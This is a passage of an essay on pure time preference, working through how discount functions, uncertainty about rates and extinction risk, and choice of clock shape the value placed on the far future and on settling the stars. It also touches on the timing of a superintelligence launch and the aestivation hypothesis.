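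An endless future at today's level is worth 100 such years to somebody who discounts at 1 per cent, 50 at 2 per cent and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. People who agree about every fact in the model could therefore disagree about whether to fund science solely because their discount rates, δ, differ. With the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth far more for faster science to be a bad bet.

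Impatience can also favour delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch an AI that vastly outperforms people, counting only the interests of those now alive. In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without such an AI and about 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. An immediate launch then lengthens expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If future years are discounted at 1 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 93 and the 40 years about 29, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 69 per cent. At 3 per cent, it falls to 44 per cent.

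If waiting makes the launch safer, there is also a best date for it. Bostrom finds that discounting postpones this date when the launch would only make life longer, but can bring it forward when the launch would also make life much better. On the model's assumptions, discounting favours an earlier date when the quality of life after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the quality of life now. With a 20 per cent risk of disaster, life would have to become more than 1.25 times as good. An impatient person cares mostly about the next few decades, so they prefer an earlier launch if it would probably improve those decades and a later one if it would mainly add centuries of life after them.

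### Extinction risk under discounting

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people who worry about human extinction need not reject pure time preference, as many of them assume they must. On their account, discounting greatly weakens the duty to make the far future proportionally slightly better, even when the improvement is enormous in absolute terms. It does much less to weaken the duty to prevent losses that are large relative to the whole future, of which extinction is the clearest example. They conclude that a preference for present wellbeing only slightly reduces the obligation to prevent extinction, and makes that obligation far more important than the obligation to maximise the sum of future wellbeing.

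They don't commit to a constant rate, and a later section covers their reasons for discounting. But a constant rate of 1 per cent is a useful test of the argument, which holds up well in one comparison and badly in another.

Pure time preference makes preventing imminent extinction more important relative to improving the distant future. Suppose humanity would otherwise live at today's level of wellbeing for a million years. Without discounting, extinction now would mean losing a million years of present-day wellbeing, and doubling everyone's wellbeing starting 1,000 years from now would add 999,000, so the two matter almost equally. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, extinction would mean losing the equivalent of 100 years and the doubling would add less than 0.005, so preventing extinction is about 22,000 times as important.

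The claim that the obligation itself shrinks only a little is harder to accept, since the loss from extinction has fallen from a million years to 100, a factor of 10,000. Still, with eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of immediate extinction by one in ten thousand would be worth about 80 million years of life at today's level. Few other projects do that much good, so in practice an impatient person has plenty of reason to work on extinction risk.

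The argument works less well against hurrying. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* puts safety far ahead of speed, but Beard and Kaczmarek read it as arguing that reaching the stars a little sooner would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now. The misreading matters because they count the rush to advanced technology among the things discounting weakens the case for. Discounting at a constant rate does weaken the case for hurrying towards distant galaxies, but it strengthens the case for hurrying towards anything that would make life much better within a century or so.

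In the earlier example, where life becomes ten times as good after 50 years, somebody who discounts at 1 per cent would count one percentage point of extinction risk as a loss of about 6.5 years of present-day wellbeing, and a one-year delay as a loss of about 5.4. They should therefore accept a delay of no more than about 14 months to remove a point of risk. A patient person who expects the end to move back along with everything else would lose nothing by waiting. If no such improvement is coming, the impatient person would lose nothing either, and Beard and Kaczmarek's conclusion holds. The disagreement depends on a forecast of how much better life could become soon.

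Discounting also affects which extinction risks matter. If humanity's wellbeing stays level, then for someone who discounts it at 1 per cent a year, extinction in a thousand years is about 22,000 times less bad than extinction today. Stern's review assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. For the same person, ending that risk permanently would raise the value of a level future from 91 years' worth of wellbeing to 100, and ending it for only a century would secure 63 per cent of that gain. For someone who doesn't discount, a century of safety would add only 100 years to an expected future of 1,000, while permanent safety would add years without limit. Impatient people should therefore want protection against the dangers of this century, and have little reason to pay for institutions that would keep humanity safe for a million years.

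Extinction risk can itself make people impatient, since it is a reason to enjoy things before the end comes. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging the risk therefore reduces the incentive to prevent it. The paper separates this risk from the ordinary risk of dying. People who care about their children can partly hedge the ordinary risk, because the children will go on enjoying things afterwards, but they have no comparable hedge against extinction.

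Even for a person with no pure time preference, a higher background risk makes the same reduction in risk less valuable. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, reducing it by a hundredth of a percentage point adds 111 years to humanity's expected future. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the same reduction adds only one year. A larger reduction can overcome this effect, since each step makes the next one more valuable. It can't overcome the effect of pure time preference, because no safety measure can lower δ, the rate of pure time preference.

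### Using resources early or late

Impatience can make people willing to damage the far future as well as ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in a note to their essay "No Easy Eutopia". In 2100, two people agree about what makes a year go well, but one of them discounts the future by 2 per cent a year. They consider a policy that would improve the next year by some amount but make every year from 2250 worse by half as much, until everything ends a million years later. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that the discounter would choose the policy and the other person would reject it.

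With these dates, the discounter would also reject the policy. After 150 years, a 2 per cent annual discount leaves about 5 per cent of the original weight. A loss of half a unit every year from then on has a discounted value of 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02, or about 1.2 to 1.3 units depending on the compounding method, which is more than the gain of one unit. The discounter would accept the policy only if the losses started around 2265 or later.

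The fifteen-year correction does not change the philosophical point. If the losses begin in 2265, the discounter accepts a total loss of nearly 500,000 units, spread over a million years, in exchange for one unit of benefit. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the discounter would accept a loss in every year from about 460 years on, for ever, in exchange for an equally large gain in one year now. If many such policies were available, the future the discounter prefers could have only a tiny fraction of the value of the future preferred by someone who does not discount.

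Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that computing early could be a real case of this kind. The idea comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017). *That is not dead which can eternal lie* tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens by proposing that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. The proposal relies on the fact that erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and should fall to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees over the next 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

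Computers can avoid much of this energy use by running their calculations reversibly, without discarding information, but they still have to erase information to correct errors. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect a civilisation that values computation to gather its resources, shut down and wait for the universe to cool. They also mention that it could end the wait earlier, in about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches a hundred-millionth of a degree, below which quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Ending it then would reduce the multiplier to about 300 million.

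Waiting 1.4 trillion years to use energy for a multiplier of 10³⁰ gives a return of only about 0.000000005 per cent a year. Anybody with a higher rate of pure time preference should use the energy now. At 1 per cent, the weight on a benefit that far away is one divided by a number with about six billion digits. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilisation could hibernate through the wait and experience it as an instant, but this helps only if discounting applies to experienced time.

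The multiplier would let a patient person with satiable values do a great deal with modest holdings. If it holds in full, the Earth's mass, converted into energy, could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues note that civilisations with limited wants might therefore stay at home and wait, although more expansionist neighbours could make that risky.

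The physics may not support any of this. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the argument assumes a civilisation must dump the disorder from its erased bits into the background radiation, when it could put the disorder elsewhere. For example, heat flowing from a hotter body to a colder one can drive an engine that powers the erasure and pushes the disorder into the colder body, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, a quantity physicists call negentropy. Each bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The background radiation plays no part, so waiting for it to cool gains nothing.

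The present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, so there is plenty of negentropy to use. Bennett and colleagues find that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought all of it to a single temperature. It can then exploit only the temperature difference between its matter and the cooling sky, and the number of further bits it can erase grows as the sky gets colder. Before then, even a civilisation whose own matter is all at one temperature can wall off some of the colder background radiation in an insulated box and use the box as a new cold body. An engine running between its matter and the box can erase more bits immediately, and the civilisation can repeat this for as long as it can reach fresh matter. They add that the same applies to any activity that needs work, such as moving stars around to make art.

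Their objection relies on a model of the effect that they built themselves, because the original paper didn't provide one, although Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the argument fairly. The model treats the background radiation as an infinite sink for heat. They concede that if it is effectively finite, both the original argument and their rebuttal could fail.

If Sandberg and colleagues are right, an impatient person who uses a star's energy today destroys up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as they get, and a patient person should give up a great deal to stop them. If Bennett and colleagues are right, early use destroys no extra computation, provided the waste heat goes into matter the civilisation controls and not into the sky. Each bit erased today then leaves the patient person one fewer bit to erase later. The two would still disagree about how much of the stock each should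 have, but the patient person would have no reason to mind the impatient one using their share first.

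## Discount functions that leave demand unbounded

Suppose Tom discounts at a constant 0.1 per cent a year. Ruth's rate starts at 10 per cent but falls the further ahead she looks, so that D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t). A benefit a century away has a weight of 0.90 for Tom and only 0.09 for Ruth. Beyond about 6,500 years, Ruth gives a benefit more weight than Tom does, and at a million years its weight is 1/100,000 for her and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for him. Receiving the galaxy's 100 billion stars at that date would be worth as much to Ruth as a million stars today, and practically nothing to Tom.

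Ruth is the more impatient of the two in every decision about her own life, but she is the one who wants distant stars. Demand depends on the tail of the discount function, meaning its behavior at very long distances, and we can infer little about the tail from impatience about the next few centuries.

### The convergence test

Settlers' holdings grow with the cube of time, so the value of an endless expansion among lasting stars is proportional to the integral of t³D(t) over all future time. Demand for the far future is bounded if this integral is finite. The integrand becomes t²D(t) if settlers use up each star on arrival, and D(t) if they never leave home.

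The test can also be stated as a comparison of rates. After t years, cubic growth increases the settlers' stars by a fraction 3/t each year, which is 0.3 per cent in year 1,000 and 0.0003 per cent in year 1,000,000. The value of each successive year shrinks only if the discount rate at that time exceeds 3/t. At a discount rate of 4/t, the value of each year falls in proportion to 1/t, but the total is still infinite because each doubling of t contributes the same amount as the one before. The total is finite if the rate stays above 4/t by some fixed proportion, however small.

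Exponential discounting passes at any positive rate, since 4/t eventually falls below every constant. At 1 per cent this happens after 400 years.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts an extra penalty on everything after the present and then applies a constant rate. Someone might multiply all later wellbeing by 0.7 and also discount it at 1 per cent a year. Every star is reached after the present, so the penalty reduces the value of the whole expansion by 30 per cent and leaves the 99 per cent horizon at 1,000 years. If the constant rate is zero, however, every later date has a weight of 0.7, so this person's demand is unbounded even though they are impatient between today and tomorrow.

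Generalised hyperbolic discounting uses the function:

D(t) = (1 + αt)^(-β/α)

The discount rate starts at β and falls to β/(1 + αt) after t years, which is close to (β/α)/t when t is large. Demand is therefore bounded only if β/α is above 4. The threshold is 3 if settlers use up stars on arrival, and 1 if they stay on one planet. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, recommend this family of functions, with any positive β/α, for valuing long-term public projects, because it discounts distant benefits much less than a constant rate does.

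In simple hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), β/α equals 1, so the function fails to bound demand even for people who stay at home. If k is 0.01, a benefit a million years away keeps about 1/10,000 of its weight. At the same k, using half the stars in the affectable universe for a year, 30 billion years from now, is worth as much as using about 17 trillion stars for a year today.

All the functions in the table start with a rate of 1 per cent a year.

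| Discount function | Weight after 100 years | Weight after a million years | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.37 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 1,000 years |
| Hyperbolic, β/α = 10 | 0.39 | 10⁻³⁰ | 3,000 years |
| Hyperbolic, β/α = 5 | 0.40 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 200,000 years |
| Hyperbolic, β/α = 4.1 | 0.41 | 10⁻¹⁴ | About 10²³ years |
| Hyperbolic, β/α = 1 | 0.50 | 10⁻⁴ | None |

The discount functions give similar weights after a century, but their horizons are far apart. A function can also pass the test and still leave demand large. With β/α at 4.1, the total is finite, but the horizon falls long after the last stars have burned out, so in practice someone with this function wants everything within reach.

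Some discount functions fall to zero more slowly than an exponential and still pass the test. *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (2008) lists the stretched exponential, whose exponent grows in proportion to time raised to a power less than one. For D(t) = e^(-√(0.01t)), the 99 per cent horizon is about 26,000 years. The paper also describes a function that levels off above zero, so that events in the remotest future keep a positive weight, and calls this result surprising. Such a function fails the test in the same way as a zero rate does.

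Declining rates can also stop falling once they reach a minimum. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves reports that the British government's 2003 guidance recommended a rate of 1 per cent for consumption more than 200 years ahead. A person whose weights on wellbeing followed the same schedule would have a horizon of about 1,000 years. Rates that fall with distance also cause people to reverse their preferences as time passes, which the next section covers.

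None of these totals is infinite in the real universe, because the number of reachable stars is finite and the stars burn out. "Unbounded" here means value keeps rising until settlers reach those limits. A simple hyperbolic discounter gets only about a thousandth of the value of a cubic expansion in the first tenth of its duration.

### When the rate is uncertain

A person may have several candidate discount functions without having settled on one. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman considered a planner who has to judge projects such as slowing climate change without knowing what return capital will earn centuries from now. That return depends on growth, technology and many other factors, and Weitzman included the rate of pure time preference among the unknowns.

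He argued that the planner should average discount factors rather than discount rates. If the rate is r, a pound in year t is worth e^(-rt) today, so its expected worth today is the average of these factors, weighted by the probability of each rate. As t grows, the factors for higher rates shrink faster and contribute less to the average, which eventually declines at close to the lowest rate.

Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, illustrate this with possible discount rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, each with a probability of one third. The effective rate, at which the average discount factor falls, starts at 2 per cent and drops to about 1.4 per cent after a century and 1.01 per cent after five centuries. Weitzman proved that the effective rate tends to the lowest of the possible long-run rates, provided that none of them is negative.

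The low rate applies when comparing one distant date with another. It does not restore the weight that a benefit has already lost. Weitzman points out that if the rate is known up to some year T and uncertain after that, benefits after T still lose at least as much weight as the known rate removes over the first T years.

A small credence can nevertheless be enough. Suppose that someone is 99 per cent confident that δ is 1 per cent and gives 1 per cent credence to δ being zero. Averaging the factors gives:

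D(t) = 0.01 + 0.99e^(-0.01t)

The two terms are equal after about 460 years. After a thousand years the effective rate is below 0.005 per cent, and the weight stays at almost exactly 0.01 from then on, even for a benefit a million years away. If this person averaged the rates instead, they would discount at 0.99 per cent, and that benefit would have a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰.

A discount weight that settles at 0.01, as it does with a credence of one in a hundred in a zero rate, fails the convergence test. At that weight, half the stars in the affectable universe, 30 billion years from now, would be worth about 5 × 10¹⁹ stars today, so somebody nearly certain that impatience is right would act almost as a patient person does. Even if the credence in a zero rate were one in 10²¹, those future stars would be worth more than one star today.

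If the lowest rate is positive, demand remains bounded but the horizon moves further into the future. The value of the whole expansion is proportional to 1/δ⁴, so dividing the rate by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. Suppose a person gives 1 per cent credence to a rate of 0.1 per cent and 99 per cent credence to a rate of 1 per cent. The low rate then accounts for about 99 per cent of the expansion's expected value, and the person's horizon is about 10,000 years.

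#### A continuous spread of rates

Someone might spread their credence smoothly over discount rates without giving any positive probability to zero. The expected value of the expansion is then proportional to the credence-weighted average of 1/δ⁴, and demand is bounded only if that average is finite. Credence in very low rates must therefore fall off quickly. Roughly, the credence in rates below a small threshold must fall by a factor of more than sixteen each time the threshold halves.

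Many natural distributions of the discount rate leave demand unbounded. Brody and Hughston show that if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L, averaging the discount factors gives exactly 1/(1 + Lt), which is simple hyperbolic discounting. They add that this distribution is the least biased assumption for someone who knows only the mean. If the rates instead follow a gamma distribution, a more flexible family, the result is generalised hyperbolic discounting, with the distribution's shape parameter in place of β/α. Demand is bounded only if the shape parameter is above 4.

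Weitzman later applied this reasoning to δ, the rate of pure time preference. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that if δ is uncertain and has even an infinitesimal probability of being near zero, the expected discounted harm from warming can approach infinity.

#### Mixtures of hyperbolic discounters

Weitzman's theorem is little help in choosing between hyperbolic functions, because all their discount rates fall to zero. Anchugina and colleagues therefore asked which hyperbolic function the average of the candidates comes to resemble. They proved that its k falls steadily towards the harmonic mean of the candidates' k values, which is the reciprocal of the average of 1/k. If k is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 per cent, the harmonic mean is about 1.64 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 2 per cent.

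In a mixture of exponential discount functions, the one with the lowest rate eventually dominates, but no candidate dominates a mixture of hyperbolic ones. At long distances a hyperbolic weight is close to 1/(kt), so the weight for k = 1 per cent stays about twice the weight for k = 2 per cent. Every candidate already fails the convergence test, so mixing them changes how much the far future is worth but not whether demand is bounded.

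### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier noticed that an equally plausible calculation reverses Weitzman's result. Suppose the return on capital will be either 1 or 3 per cent a year for ever, with equal probability, and everyone will learn which immediately after deciding whether to fund a project. The project costs 5 pence now and pays £1 in 200 years.

Weitzman's method converts the future pound into present money. It is worth 13.5 pence at 1 per cent and a quarter of a penny at 3 per cent. The average is 6.9 pence, which is more than the 5 pence cost, so the planner should accept the project. Gollier's method converts the cost into future money. If the planner invested the 5 pence instead, it would grow to 37 pence at 1 per cent and to about £20 at 3 per cent. The average is over £10, which is more than the pound the project would return, so the planner should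 reject it. Over longer periods, the effective rate falls towards 1 per cent under Weitzman's method and rises towards 3 per cent under Gollier's.

Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both methods add up pounds from different scenarios as if an extra pound did the same good in each. But the £20 arrives only if capital grows at 3 per cent for two centuries, in which case people will be far richer and an extra pound will do them much less good.

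If each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing and people save optimally, the Ramsey rule implies that the falling benefit of an extra pound cancels the interest, after allowing for δ. The 37 pence in one scenario and the £20 in the other then each count for as much as 5 pence today. The project's pound counts for 6.9 pence on average, so Weitzman's method gives the right answer. For other assumptions about consumption, Gollier and Weitzman adjust the probability of each scenario for how much good an extra pound would do there. Both methods then give the same effective rate, which declines towards the lowest possible rate.

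Other economists reach the same conclusion in different ways. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proves that the future-value method can reject projects that would raise expected wellbeing. Greaves finds a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's original conclusion is correct, although economists disagree about why and under what conditions. Gollier shows that the declining rate depends on persistent shocks to the return on capital, and that the effective rate should stay flat if each period's return is independent of the one before. But Szekeres argues in *The real solution of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle* that the case for declining rates is based on a fallacy.

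### Uncertain extinction risk

A constant risk of extinction shrinks later value just as a discount rate does, so uncertainty about either has the same effect. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that someone who is sure the yearly risk is constant, and so that humanity will eventually die out, can still expect an infinitely long future on average if they are uncertain how low the risk is.

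The derivation is in Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, which explains why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. Suppose that the yearly risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and K. Averaging the survival chances over all these risks gives:

S(t) = (1 − e^(-Kt))/(Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), which has the same tail as simple hyperbolic discounting. If K is 0.2 per cent, the average risk is 0.1 per cent, the figure in Stern's review. Someone certain that the risk is 0.1 per cent gives humanity a chance of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of lasting a million years, while someone uncertain between zero and 0.2 per cent gives it a chance of one in 2,000.

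After t years, the effective risk is about 1/t a year. It falls because each year of survival is further evidence that the risk was low all along, not because the world has become safer. Similarly, the longer a physicist watches an atom of unknown half-life without seeing it decay, the longer they should expect it to last.

The result holds under quite pessimistic assumptions. If the risk grows as some power b of time, and its scale is uncertain in the same way, then S(t) falls as t^-(b+1). The convergence test passes only if the risk grows faster than the cube of time. The tail becomes exponential if we are certain that the risk will stay above some positive minimum, however low. Ord also finds that an exponentially growing risk removes the effect. This may be why people's remaining life expectancy does not increase with age, since their risk of death rises exponentially in later life.

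This matters most to somebody whose only reason for discounting is extinction. At Stern's constant 0.1 per cent, their horizon is about 10,000 years. If 0.1 per cent is instead the average of a range of rates that reaches down to zero, they have no finite horizon. Tarsney likewise finds that uncertainty about his models' parameters strengthens the case for trying to improve the far future, though the case then relies on small probabilities of enormous outcomes.

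Someone whose pure time preference is certainly 1 per cent remains bounded. Multiplying e^(-0.01t) by a chance of survival can only make it smaller.

### Uncertainty about what matters

The function 0.01 + 0.99e^(-0.01t) could describe a person who is sure of their values. *Being serious about non-commitment* uses mixtures of two exponentials to model people who favour the present, with no moral uncertainty involved. A person who is sure of their values and discounts this way has unbounded demand. But somebody who is 99 per cent confident in a rate of 1 per cent and 1 per cent confident in a rate of zero does not yet have a discount function. They get one only by averaging across moral views, which requires a common scale for the value each view assigns.

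Uncertainty about extinction raises no such problem, because a happy life counts the same whether the world turns out to be safe or dangerous. Weitzman's 1998 argument covered both kinds of uncertainty, and Greaves notes that his later survey of economists' opinions averaged over both in the same way. She also reports that Kenneth Arrow and others claimed in a 2014 paper that the two kinds "require different approaches", but gave no argument and proposed no alternative.

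The calculation above assumed that a unit of wellbeing today has the same value on the patient and impatient views. If we instead set the value of a unit in the year 1,000 to one on both views, a unit today would be worth one on the patient view and about 22,000 on the impatient view, or about 21,800 on average with the same credences. A unit in the year 1,000 would then count for 1/21,800 of a unit today, compared with 1/100 under the original assumption. If we equated the values of a unit a million years from now, its weight relative to a unit today would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, because the impatient view would determine almost all of the average.

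A third option is to give each view equal influence overall. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on variance voting, a method for theories that have no common unit, which rescales them so that their values have equal variance across the options. A simpler rule with a similar purpose sets the value of the whole expansion to one on both views.

The choice of scale makes a huge difference in practice. Suppose the person with 99 per cent credence in impatience must decide how long a delay in settling space to accept in order to remove one percentage point of extinction risk. If the views agree about the value of a unit today, the expansion is worth vastly more on the patient view, and the longest acceptable delay is about 50 million years, on Ord's estimate of how slowly galaxies recede out of reach. If the whole expansion is worth one on both views, a percentage point of risk reduces expected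 value by 1 per cent on each. A year's delay also reduces it by 1 per cent on the impatient view and by almost nothing on the patient one, so the longest acceptable delay is about one year.

The puzzle about money had a similar structure, since Weitzman's method fixed the value of a pound today and Gollier's fixed it at the later date. They could reconcile their methods because the good that a pound does is a common measure across scenarios. The same reconciliation isn't available for views with different values of δ, because those views differ on the measure itself.

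In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney proposes comparing moral theories only where they share principles strong enough to support the comparison. Discounted and ordinary utilitarians agree on much, including what makes a life go well at any given moment. But this agreement settles only how to compare benefits at the same date, not the date at which the two views give a benefit the same value.

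Because D(0) is 1 on every view, it seems natural to match the views at the present if impatience consists of caring less about later people than an impartial observer would. This is less natural if impatience comes from a special concern for people close to us, since the impatient view would then add weight to the present and give distant people the same weight as the patient view does. The present also moves, so somebody who used the same method in a thousand years would match the views at a different date.

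Matching the views today also causes a problem with negative discount rates. Weitzman's theorem excludes them, but a morally uncertain person might give some credence to the view that later wellbeing matters more. At a rate of −0.1 per cent, a benefit a million years away has a weight of about 10⁴³⁴, so even a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in this view would outweigh every other consideration. A method that lets a 1 per cent credence in patience determine how the far future is valued would, for the same reason, let this view determine it instead.

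Some philosophers avoid the problem of scale by not averaging. Greaves describes two such positions: that uncertainty about values is irrelevant to what a person should do, and that a person should act on the moral view they find most likely. On the second, someone 99 per cent confident in a rate of 1 per cent should discount at that rate, and their horizon is still about 1,000 years.

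## Which clock and whose present the discounting uses

A horizon of 1,000 years is measured on some clock from some starting date. The calculations so far used calendar years counted from today. Someone could accept a discount rate of 1 per cent a year but choose a different clock or starting date, and their demand for distant stars could then change from almost nothing to nearly everything.

### Calendar time and experienced time

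Experienced time is the time that passes for the person who waits. It usually matches calendar time, but someone who hibernates for a million years and spends one waking year on preparation and recovery experiences a wait of only one year.

Very fast travel has a similar effect, because clocks on a ship moving at nearly the speed of light run slowly compared with clocks on Earth. Suppose a ship crosses the galaxy, a distance of 100,000 light-years, accelerating at 1 g for the first half of the trip and braking at the same rate for the second, so that its passengers feel their normal weight. The trip takes about 100,000 years by Earth's clocks and about 22 years by the ship's. Nobody knows how to build such a ship. Even a rocket that turned its fuel perfectly into light would have to weigh ten billion times as much at launch as on arrival.

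The table gives the weight, at a discount rate of 1 per cent, of a benefit that comes at the end of each wait.

| Wait | Calendar years | Experienced years | Weight by the calendar | Weight by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernating for a million years | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 0.99 |
| Crossing the galaxy at 1 g | 100,000 | 22 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0.80 |
| Reaching Andromeda at 1 g | 2,500,000 | 29 | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷ | 0.75 |
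| A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, waiting for a probe to reach the nearest star at light speed | 4.2 | 4,200 | 0.96 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

On long journeys at 1 g, the ship time is about 1.94 × ln(1.03d) years, where d is the distance in light-years. Doubling the distance adds about 16 months, which lowers the discount weight by 1.3 per cent, and multiplies the number of stars within range by eight. The argument for a cap on the value of cosmic expansion assumed that resources grow no faster than some power of time. But on a traveller's clock, the number of stars within range grows exponentially, at a continuous rate of about 155 per cent a year, until the expansion of space puts further galaxies out of reach.

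One traveller can visit only a few of those stars, but a sleeper can wait for other people or machines to collect them. A commenter on Goetz's post, *Rationalists don't care about the future*, pointed out that someone who discounts by experienced time and can pause their own experience should stay frozen for as long as possible while probes settle the galaxies. The commenter did not want to do this, and did not care whether happy people filled distant galaxies in five years or in a billion.

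A sleeper who has linear values and discounts by experienced time wants every star the probes can reach. If the sleeper's values are satiable, demand stays small, because one planet for about 460 waking years still gives them 98 per cent of all the value they could get. Those years could now come at any date, however.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation would sleep until the universe cools only if the sleep carried little risk and did not require the sleepers to give up other goods. The civilisation would also have to be coordinated enough to overcome differences in its members' time preferences, since otherwise the least patient could stay awake and use up the stock. Low risk may be the hardest condition to meet, because risk accumulates with calendar time, and even 0.1 per cent a year would make surviving a million-year sleep almost impossible.

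Discounting by experienced time can also bring the horizon much closer. Goetz's calculation includes a factor for minds that run faster than ours and so experience more time in each calendar year. With a speed-up of 100, all but 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value arrives in the first ten calendar years. This figure is correct, though Goetz's figure for ordinary speed was wrong. The same speed-up cuts the model's 99 per cent horizon from about 120 years to a little over one. In a comment, Goetz called a speed-up of 1,000 a conservative forecast for human-level software.

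Minds that fast, discounting at 1 per cent per experienced year, would have a horizon of about one calendar year. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so they would want almost nothing outside the solar system. But they might be able to slow down or pause, in which case how much of the cosmos they wanted would depend on a speed they could choose.

### Whose experience counts

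Some people think that hibernation refutes discounting by calendar time. *The Cryonics reductio against pure time preference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers people who have their brains frozen in the hope of being revived in a later century and living much longer. It argues that if an experience is worth less merely because it comes later, this plan is irrational, because the life after waking would be worth far less than the same life now.

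That conclusion doesn't follow for modest discount rates and short sleeps. If revival were certain, an endless happy life beginning after a century's sleep would be worth 37 years of life today to someone who discounts at 1 per cent by the calendar. Forty ordinary years starting now would be worth only 33, so this person should choose to be frozen. The argument is much stronger for a sleep of 1,000 years, because the endless life is then worth less than two days today. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone would turn it down to keep two more days now.

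One commenter on the post, who also rejects pure time preference, pointed out that defenders of pure time preference could separate selfish wishes from moral judgements. They might not care whether ten happy years of their own come now or in 500 years, and still hold that a world in which those years come now is better. Another commenter suggested that people discount because they expect to become less and less like their present selves. Freezing would not cause that change, so on this view a harm just before entering the chamber would be as bad as the same harm just after leaving it.

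Experienced time is therefore a plausible clock for discounting within a person's own life, but it works badly for a moral view that discounts everybody's wellbeing. If the evaluator's experience set the clock, a health minister could make an epidemic a century from now matter almost as much as one today by arranging to hibernate until it arrived, even though this would change nothing about the epidemic or its victims.

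Discounting by the clock of the people who benefit removes the horizon. The economist Tyler Cowen observes that our unborn descendants are not "sitting around, waiting impatiently" for their lives to start. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), he concludes that impatience may justify wanting a steak dinner sooner, but can't justify discounting people who do not yet exist. If delay counts only when the beneficiary experiences it, a person born in a million years has waited no longer at birth than a person born today. The later years of each life might still count for less, but every generation would start with the same weight.

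To have bounded demand, a moral view must therefore count calendar years, and Cowen objects to this too. Suppose we send astronauts on a long journey at nearly the speed of light, and they will return millions of years from now, hardly older. Should discounting lead us not to give them enough fuel to land safely? In the 1 g ship, a trip across the galaxy and back takes 45 years for the crew and about 200,000 years on Earth. At 1 per cent a year, a crew member's life at landing has a weight of 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, so even the smallest saving on fuel today would be worth more than the whole crew.

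If we refuse to let the astronauts die, Cowen asks, how do they differ from anyone else who will be alive in the distant future? A defender of discounting can answer that they are alive now and that we sent them. These differences are real, but they are reasons to care about people who already exist or for whom we are responsible, not reasons to discount time. Anyone who relies on them concedes that delay alone does not make the crew's lives matter less.

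Cowen also argues that relativity leaves no fact of the matter about when "now" is, since observers who move relative to one another assign different dates to distant events. This is a weaker objection to bounded demand than the astronaut example. Two observers with a relative speed of a thousandth of the speed of light, about that of neighbouring galaxies, disagree by only about 2,500 years in 2.5 million about when a signal sent today will reach Andromeda. The signal's arrival has practically no weight on either date. Only observers moving at close to the speed of light would date it much earlier.

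### A fixed date or a moving present

Discounting by calendar years also needs a starting point. A person in 2026 might give wellbeing in 2126 a weight of 0.37. If they always discount from the current year, that weight will rise to 1 as 2126 approaches, but if they always discount from 2026, it will stay at 0.37.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz illustrates the difference by imagining that he looks forward to drinking champagne next 26 September. He may give the pleasure extra weight because the day is his birthday, and that weight will not change as the day approaches. But if he gives it less weight because the day is months away, the weight will grow as the day gets closer.

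Philosophers draw a similar distinction. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls a bias "centered" if it depends on where events lie relative to the present, and "uncentered" if it does not. His example of the second is Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Garfield is even relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. Someone who always discounts from 2026, even in later years, also has an uncentered bias, but it is tied to a year instead of a day of the week.

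The usual complaint against Garfield is that the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer one pain to another. Podgorski finds this less decisive than it looks because, on a view dating back to David Hume, people need no reasons for their basic preferences. But anyone who thinks preferences need reasons will ask someone who discounts from a fixed date why that date is special.

### Keeping to a plan

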